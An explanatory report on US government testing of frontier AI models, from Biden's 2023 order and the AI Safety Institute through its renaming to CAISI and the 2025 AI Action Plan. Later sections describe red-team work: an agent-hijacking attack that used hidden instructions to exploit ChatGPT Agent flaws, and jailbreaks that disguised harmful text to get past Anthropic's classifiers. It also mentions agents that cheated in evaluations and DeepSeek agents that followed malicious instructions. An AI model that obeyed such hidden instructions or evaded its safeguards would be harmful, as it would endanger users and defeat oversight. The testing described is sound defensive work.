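# US government testing of frontier AI models since the 2025 AI Action Plan

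## How did the United States come to test frontier AI models?

The United States government tests some of the most capable artificial intelligence models, often before the public can use them. Testing began under President Joe Biden at the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute (AISI). It has continued under President Donald Trump, whose Commerce Secretary renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Developers take part by agreement. For a little over a year, the government also required companies to report their largest training runs, but that requirement ended with Biden's presidency.

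A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models. Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. They don't program its abilities directly, so even they have to find out after training what it can do.

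A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give the model a program with a known security flaw and count how often it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to get the model to give harmful answers or behave unexpectedly.

### Why a government would want access before release

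The United States came to test frontier models partly because access before release gives agencies a head start. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can take them back. A company can more easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but attackers and defenders still get access to it on the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says early access gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive cyber uses and a better chance of catching weaknesses early.

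The government also has expertise that companies lack. Developers can judge whether their models write good code, but it takes classified knowledge to judge whether an answer about a nuclear weapon is correct and more useful than what a library holds, and most people with that knowledge work for the government. To use this expertise, AISI formed a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. They were to build tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises.

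Another, simpler argument for outside testing is that a company has a financial interest in how its own model scores. But the Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems makes those systems a target, and that participating companies may face probing questions about how they built their models.

### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

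Federal policy on frontier models started in July 2023, when the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies to red-team their models, reduce harmful capabilities and guard against unauthorised release. Sixteen companies had signed up by August 2024, according to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology. The commitments covered the companies' own conduct and did not give government testers access to the models.

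The first binding instrument was the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of its length concerns other matters, among them workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. For frontier models the important part is a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" was a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful across many contexts, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Biden's order gave three examples of such tasks:

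- helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep people from using those abilities. This was presumably because safeguards can fail.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming these models. The Department of Energy got the same deadline to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

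That same week, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that NIST would house a new institute to carry out the order's priorities. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) said it would develop standards for safety, security and testing, and provide environments for evaluating known and emerging risks. She later named Elizabeth Kelly its first director, and more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined a consortium to support it.

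AISI had no power to demand models, so it had to ask companies for access. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would study capabilities and risks jointly with the companies. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute).

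The agreements went well beyond the 2023 promises, since government staff would now examine the models directly. But they still had large gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. The August 2024 announcement did not include Google, Meta or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### The duty to report large training runs

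While AISI negotiated for access, another part of the Commerce Department was working on compulsory reporting. Biden's order had told the department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a dual-use foundation model. Because nobody can measure a model's dangers before it exists, the order used the amount of computing in a training run as a stand-in. The requirement applied above 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication), or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

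Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they trained any models. The requirement covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second whose machines were in one data centre and joined by fast networking.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $100 million, a sum that very few American companies had then spent on one run. The European Union had set its own threshold at 10^25 operations, or around $10 million, and Clark expected it to catch more companies than regulators anticipated.

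The department's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president gather information from industry, by subpoena if necessary, to judge whether the country's industrial base can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published. The procedure would have worked like this:

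1. Each quarter, a company or person in the United States would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, under way or planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau would reply with questions about the training plans, the ownership and protection of the weights, the results of red-team tests, and other matters of safety or national security.
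3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify a reply.
4. A company with nothing new would confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range was surprisingly wide for an office that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though the bureau had reason to be vague because the act restricts disclosure of survey answers. All or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation.

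Critics objected to the use of a defence statute. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, contrasted the act's purpose with the order's broad concern for "societal harms" such as discrimination and lost jobs. This objection applies more to the order as a whole than to the reporting rule, which the bureau had justified almost entirely in military terms. The bureau said arms makers would build AI models into aircraft, satellites and cyber defences, so the government needed to know whether those models were reliable and secure. It also said the government had to prepare for adversaries using AI models. The bureau included questions about biological weapons and self-replicating models on the same grounds. National security was therefore already much of the legal justification for the rule in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

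The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, or 4.6 times the threshold. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, had used about a fifth of the threshold. A cluster exactly at the reporting line, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would need about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations and about 53 days to train Grok-3. Real clusters never sustain their theoretical maximum, so the training would take considerably longer in practice.

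If the proposed rule had been in force in 2024 and xAI had planned this run for that autumn, the company would have listed it in the notification due on 15 July. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, including any about red-team results. The rule would neither have led officials to test the model nor prevented xAI from releasing it whenever it chose.

### What the revocation ended

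None of this happened, because the rule was never finalized and never took effect. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when the policy database AGORA saved a copy of it, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (AGORA, 2024).

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, and none are specific to AI. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave an AI-specific reason, calling existing AI policies barriers to innovation. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's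 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". It also gave them 180 days to write the AI Action Plan.

Revoking the order ended the reporting duty and its thresholds, and the proposed rule lost its purpose. The Defense Production Act remained in force, since a president cannot repeal a statute by order. The Bureau of Industry and Security also kept its general survey programme, which the AI rule would have used to collect answers. In 2025 the bureau asked to extend the programme in *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, expecting 28,000 respondents across American industry.

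According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released about a month after the revocation. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The duty was written for a handful of training runs, so it would soon have needed a higher threshold or a larger staff.

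AISI survived, although it had been founded to serve the revoked order. Its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the reporting duty, and neither of the January orders mentioned them. These voluntary agreements lasted, while the reporting duty ended even though it rested on a national defence statute. One case cannot settle whether being voluntary or resting on national security matters more to oversight surviving a change of government, especially when the revocation also covered dozens of unrelated orders.

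### Agreement, reporting and licensing

These measures differ greatly in what the government can see and stop, but people often call them all "regulation" or "testing".

In testing by agreement, as under the 2024 memoranda, a developer lets government staff examine a model. The staff can study it very closely, including versions the public never sees, but the developer decides whether to take part and can set terms.

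Mandatory reporting obliges even companies that would rather not cooperate to hand over information, and it can reveal a training run months before there is a model to test. However, the government receives the company's own account, and the 2024 proposal would not have given it the power to hold back a release. Biden's officials meant reporting requirements to work alongside voluntary measures, and Raimondo presented the combination as a step towards safe development.

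Under licensing, which goes further, a company needs the government's permission before it acts, and the government can refuse. Neither Biden's order nor the proposed rule required a licence to train or release a model. The closest American examples concern exports. A Biden-era rule restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of models trained above a computing threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration later dropped it. More recently, the Commerce Department drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

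China hawks and AI safety advocates in Washington often support the same export controls, though their priorities differ. China hawks judge technology policy mainly by how it affects competition with China, and they usually want strict controls to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. AI safety advocates want policy to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. Many of those who support the controls do so because fewer well-equipped developers would mean less pressure to race. The two groups often disagree about domestic regulation. Many hawks fear that binding rules would slow American companies and help Chinese ones, while many advocates think a dangerous model is dangerous whoever builds it. The Action Plan of July 2025 addressed priorities of both groups. It recommended tighter enforcement of chip controls and, as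 the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) records, put CAISI in the lead on evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

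## What changed with the 2025 renaming and the AI Action Plan?

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new task list left out harm to civil rights and models that act on their own. The list added assessing rival countries' AI and arguing against foreign regulation. Seven weeks later, the White House's AI Action Plan confirmed CAISI's lead on testing but placed no duty on frontier model developers.

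The announcement also settled whether the office would survive. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote in July 2025 that the office's future had been uncertain until then. A week after the announcement, NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that CAISI would stay within NIST.

### Lutnick's task list and AISI's

Lutnick gave his reasons in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It isn't clear which standards he meant, since AISI had no power to impose any and the reporting duty had already ended. Most of the tasks he then gave CAISI are also based on national security.

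The *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which Biden issued on 24 October, describes AISI's job most fully. Trump did not revoke it when he revoked Biden's AI order, so it formally stayed in force for a year after the renaming.

Lutnick kept AISI's role as the government's main contact for AI companies, in almost the same words. Under Biden's memorandum, the purpose of that contact was voluntary testing for "safety, security, and trustworthiness", while Lutnick described it as testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI. His statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

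CAISI also kept the lead on unclassified evaluations. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's list included all three, plus system autonomy. AISI had to check whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models. Where appropriate, its tests also had to cover privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and other civil rights.

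Lutnick's wording does not forbid tests of autonomy, since "such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" may narrow the list. A tester can demonstrate a cyber risk by having a model break into a practice network, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model would evade human control. By the time someone can, it may be too late to do much.

Biden's memorandum gave AISI 180 days, until late April 2025, to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. AISI then had to share its findings, and any fixes it thought appropriate, with the developer and the president's national security adviser. At least once a year, it had to report to the president on what it had found and whether the fixes worked. Lutnick's statement has no deadlines, no minimum number of tests, no instructions on who should receive the results and no mention of testing before release. Early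 access continued anyway. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March 2026 that CAISI's agreements covered models before and after release.

Lutnick changed the work on guidelines and coordination less. CAISI still writes guidance for industry, though his statement limits it to security, whereas AISI also had to advise developers on misuse such as harassment and impersonation. CAISI still works with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, as AISI did through the TRAINS taskforce. Biden had ordered every agency that tested AI systems to send AISI the results within 30 days. A Commerce Secretary cannot give other departments such an order, and Lutnick said only that CAISI would coordinate with them.

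The assessment of foreign AI was new. CAISI would compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, study how widely people were adopting foreign ones, and assess the state of international competition. It would also look for malign foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later. Biden had already asked AISI for benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding, but none of AISI's tasks involved comparing countries.

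The clearest reversal was in international work. In May 2024 Raimondo announced plans for a global network of safety institutes, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. In a separate release that month, the Commerce Department said it hoped the rules for AI would come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". Lutnick instead told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Technical cooperation continued, however. CAISI still had an agreement with the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026, and the two later tested a Chinese model together.

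### The Action Plan's provisions on testing

The White House made its case for testing American models in the diplomacy and security part of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). According to the plan, the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because American companies currently build the most capable models, the dangers in those models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have in the near future, and the government should understand those dangers as they emerge.

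With this argument, officials can examine American models without accusing the developers of anything, so a China hawk can easily accept it. But it is a better argument for studying a model than for delaying its release. If the main worry is what an adversary will eventually build, holding back an American model does little to help unless the adversary could steal or copy it.

The plan's recommendations on testing and related work are instructions to agencies:

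| Recommendation | Who should carry it out |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI leads, with developers and agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and compare US and adversary capabilities | CAISI leads, with national security agencies |
| Build and update national security evaluations | CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions |
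| Recruit leading AI researchers | Federal agencies, including NIST and CAISI, the Energy and Defense Departments, and the intelligence agencies |
| Evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | CAISI |
| Develop interpretability, control and robustness methods | The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
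| Publish guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI |
| Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | CAISI, for federal agencies and researchers |
| Write security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work | The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI |
| Share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure | The Department of Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office |

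The row on adversaries' AI repeats two of Lutnick's tasks almost word for word. The plan treats frontier developers as partners and sets no consequence for a company that declines to be one. The White House praised the revocation of Biden's AI order, which it said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In the plan's passage on open-weight models, it described the decision whether and how to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer". Congress had not passed a law requiring testing either.

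### Interpretability, biosecurity and bias

The White House also wanted research into interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output. Control research looks for ways to keep a model within limits even if it would otherwise misbehave. Robustness research tries to make models resist inputs that attackers have crafted to make them fail. The plan's stated reason for this work is military. Developers often can't explain a model's outputs, so the model is hard to predict and hard to use where lives are at stake. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme, and several agencies would organise a hackathon for academics to probe AI systems for weaknesses.

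This brings back some of the concern with autonomy that Lutnick's list left out, but as research rather than a required test. Commanders, like safety researchers, have a problem if they can't predict what a model will do. Still, the White House's list of risks to look for in frontier models did not include a model escaping its developer's control.

The White House also called for an "evaluations ecosystem". Besides the guidelines and meetings in the table, this included research on measurement at NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The last two would also pay for testbeds, which are secure places to try out AI systems under realistic conditions. The plan goes further in saying that, over time, regulators "should explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law". Regulators could then give test results legal weight without a new statute, though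 only in fields they already regulate, such as medical devices or banking.

On biosecurity, the plan would require institutions that receive federal research funding to buy made-to-order DNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and check who is ordering, since a customer could use the DNA to build a dangerous pathogen. The White House wanted enforcement mechanisms for this requirement, "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wanted suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, which would help against someone who splits an order among several suppliers so that no single one sees the whole sequence.

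The White House doubted voluntary compliance among DNA suppliers and their customers but relied on it among AI developers. One explanation is that the government can attach conditions to the research it funds, but it doesn't fund the training of most frontier models. In its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commended the recommendation on evaluations, having earlier urged the administration to make CAISI prioritise biosecurity. It expected that a shared customer database would need funding from Congress.

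The nearest thing to a requirement for frontier developers concerns political bias. Under the plan, the government would buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump issued an order to this effect, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the same day. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. But *Trump's Plan for AI*, by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

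The White House wanted research and, "as appropriate", published evaluations of how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor answers. AISI's mandate had also covered bias and freedom of expression, but as civil rights issues and without singling out any country. Under the plan, an American developer whose model has a political slant could lose federal contracts, while CAISI could publish its evaluation of a Chinese developer's model, with any further effect depending on readers.

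### First reactions

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on emerging technology, welcomed the renaming. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and added that lawmakers still had to give the centre enough resources and authority (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). A month later, Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

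Carson was mostly right about the tests. The three main risk areas survived, as did the voluntary agreements and the office's place in NIST. The TRAINS taskforce also carried on under CAISI's leadership. Carvao was right that the priorities around the tests had changed. In March 2026 NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
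- tracking competition with China
- secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Much safety work could fall under secure deployment, and CAISI has addressed model misbehavior in published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. But none of the five areas explicitly covers severe harm from American models. Carvao's claim that competitiveness now came above everything else is harder to reconcile with CAISI's task list, which still included leading evaluations of weapons and cyber risks.

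The Action Plan got a warmer reception than the renaming, including from people who wanted more oversight. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the national security evaluations at the top of the list, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. In *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also approved of keeping the government at the forefront of such evaluations.

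In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Brandie Nonnecke compared the proposed evaluations ecosystem to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals. The comparison goes too far, because a drug company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it, while the plan lets developers decide whether to release a model. Her warning that officials could use vague language about "ideology" to exclude developers they disliked has more support in the plan, which doesn't define an objective model or include a test for one.

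IAPS researchers called the plan a very promising start but had reservations about the core of its testing scheme. Ee and O'Brien counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan, but no statute establishes it, so a later administration could close it without congressional approval. Jenny Marron observed that the three executive orders Trump had issued by then covered only the parts of the plan that promoted AI, not its security provisions.

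Their colleague Oscar Delaney noted that the plan includes meaningful oversight of adversaries' AI but asks for little transparency from American developers. He was especially concerned about models that companies use internally, which are ahead of what adversaries have. If American models are a preview of future threats, as the plan assumes, these internal models are the earliest preview, but the plan gives the government no right to see them.

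Oliver Guest and O'Brien also objected that the focus on a race with China plays down the danger of powerful systems "operating outside of any human's control". They thought the two countries might need to agree on shared guardrails. The plan does not propose this, and its passage on international bodies is mostly about countering Chinese influence in them.

### Progress after one year

The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence. Its report, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), lists seven as completed by 27 August 2026, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It lists the other 33 as "not publicly verifiable", a category that may include work the government has done in secret. An agency could complete a recommendation just by publishing a document.

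Agencies clearly did what the White House wanted on Chinese models. The Wilson Center cites CAISI's work on three of them: evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, conducted with the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had also reported that earlier DeepSeek models repeated Communist Party narratives.

The recommendation to test American frontier models is much harder to check. CAISI has agreements with developers and shares results with them confidentially, so the public knows the agreements exist but not what most of the tests found. The Wilson Center also found no public record of how agencies use the published evaluations in procurement or in protecting infrastructure. It suggested that this might be because the industry itself is confused about the relevance of benchmarks. Another possible reason is that the plan doesn't specify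 any decision that should depend on the results.

Work on new evaluations has progressed slowly. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale and the government had announced in February 2025, before the renaming. The government chose chemistry as the subject. The benchmark came 20 months after the announcement, in a field where models change every few months.

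CAISI made more visible progress on guidelines. By March 2026, NIST had released draft guidance on automated evaluations and publications on statistical methods and on monitoring models after deployment. NIST reported that CAISI also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support tests of models during procurement. In November 2026 the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a user can do with a model than without it.

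Some of the other matches are looser. For the meetings on evaluation, NIST's briefing cited a webinar series run by its Information Technology Laboratory, which drew more than 1,700 registrants in March 2026. The White House had wanted CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together, which a public webinar doesn't really do. NIST says it has also set up a consortium with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The revision of the Risk Management Framework was still to come in March, and the briefing did not mention the DARPA programme. By August NIST had an initial draft on data-centre security.

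Biosecurity made the least progress. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide rule with the enforcement mechanisms the White House wanted for DNA screening. A 2024 framework still relied on suppliers attesting that they followed the screening rules. The center also found no mechanism for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

CAISI has struggled to keep leaders and to recruit leading researchers. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking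 why.

Control of CAISI has been moving towards the White House. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the White House's science director and the National Cyber Director to help manage CAISI. Some critics fear that political officials will soften its findings to please the industry, though others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps funding. The AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead role but included nothing to protect its independence.

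In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 Biden memorandum that had defined AISI's role. The new memorandum deals mainly with the government's own use of AI and doesn't mention CAISI. It assigns the drafting of standard test methods for national security to the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. Trump also issued a separate order on reviewing frontier models that month. By late July, Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the White House's response to security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan.

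By October 2026 the administration had renamed the office again, this time to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The mandate barely changed with this renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the mission Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI".

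## How does CAISI test models, and what has it found?

CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers, often before release and with some of the safeguards switched off. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have described security flaws that CAISI found and the companies fixed, but most results on American models remain private. CAISI's detailed public reports are about Chinese models, which it usually judges to be several months behind the best American ones. A small budget and frequent changes of director limit how much testing it can do.

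### From the agreement to the feedback

Before testing an American model, CAISI signs an agreement with its developer. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, but NIST didn't say which terms had changed. Of the three large developers missing from the 2024 announcement, only Meta still had no announced agreement.

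The developer then gives CAISI access, sometimes in stages. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test, from July 2025, of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and use a computer on someone's behalf. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. So even when a test starts before release, the main findings may come later.

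According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave American and British government testers several early versions of its safeguards, some before it put them into use. It also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about, so they could focus their search for flaws.

An agreement doesn't guarantee early access to every model. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute until after release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still find problems later, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

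Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write a software attack, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, so the government has reason to learn what the model can do without them.

Safeguards come in two layers. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they often add separate programs, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, CAISI measured the abilities of three American models with the classifiers switched off and the trained refusals still in place. When it tested safeguards, it used the public versions of American models.

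Anthropic has gone further by giving government testers versions of its models with no protection. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they knew how close each attempt had come to succeeding.

The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, which tests on subjects such as nuclear weapons may need. Experts from other agencies can take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. Its subjects include nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, which go well beyond the three risks Lutnick named. One member, the National Security Agency, has a separate role in the review Trump ordered in June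 2026.

After a test, CAISI tells the developer what it found. It can't order a fix, and NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". The agreements are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and how the United States compares with its competitors, so officials learn something from a test even if the developer changes nothing.

NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations includes tests of some leading models that were still unreleased in May 2026. But the count seems to combine tests before and after release, and NIST didn't say how many models or companies it covers. Forty tests of successive versions of five models would leave much more unexamined than tests of 40 different models.

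### What OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. The team reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

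This is good evidence that outside testers can find things a company has missed. OpenAI had done its own security testing, and a traditional security team might have dismissed the two flaws, as CAISI's team did at first. Seeing how the parts of the attack worked together required knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI models. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent to help find its own flaws.

OpenAI's post also describes extensive work by the UK AI Security Institute, not CAISI, on safeguards against biological misuse. The UK institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. OpenAI says it has also worked with CAISI for more than a year to evaluate its models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, but the post includes no results from that work.

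Anthropic's testers focused on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, or requests worded to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. They found that they could evade early classifiers by misrepresenting the context of a request or disguising harmful text. Some attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests.

Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attack. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and it turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account in September 2025. The company credits CAISI and the British institute jointly, so the public can't tell which of them found each weakness.

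Both accounts come from companies that had mostly solved the problems they described and had an interest in looking cooperative. I expect they left out any flaws that were expensive to fix or that they chose not to fix. Still, the companies did make real changes to widely used products, and no law required them to.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's first major public evaluation came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The centre used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

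The main results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, were as follows:

- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
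- Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

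Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". It was the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Axios expected the results to strengthen the position of China hawks who wanted to ban DeepSeek on government devices. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, said he hoped the results would win more bipartisan support for a bill to impose that ban.

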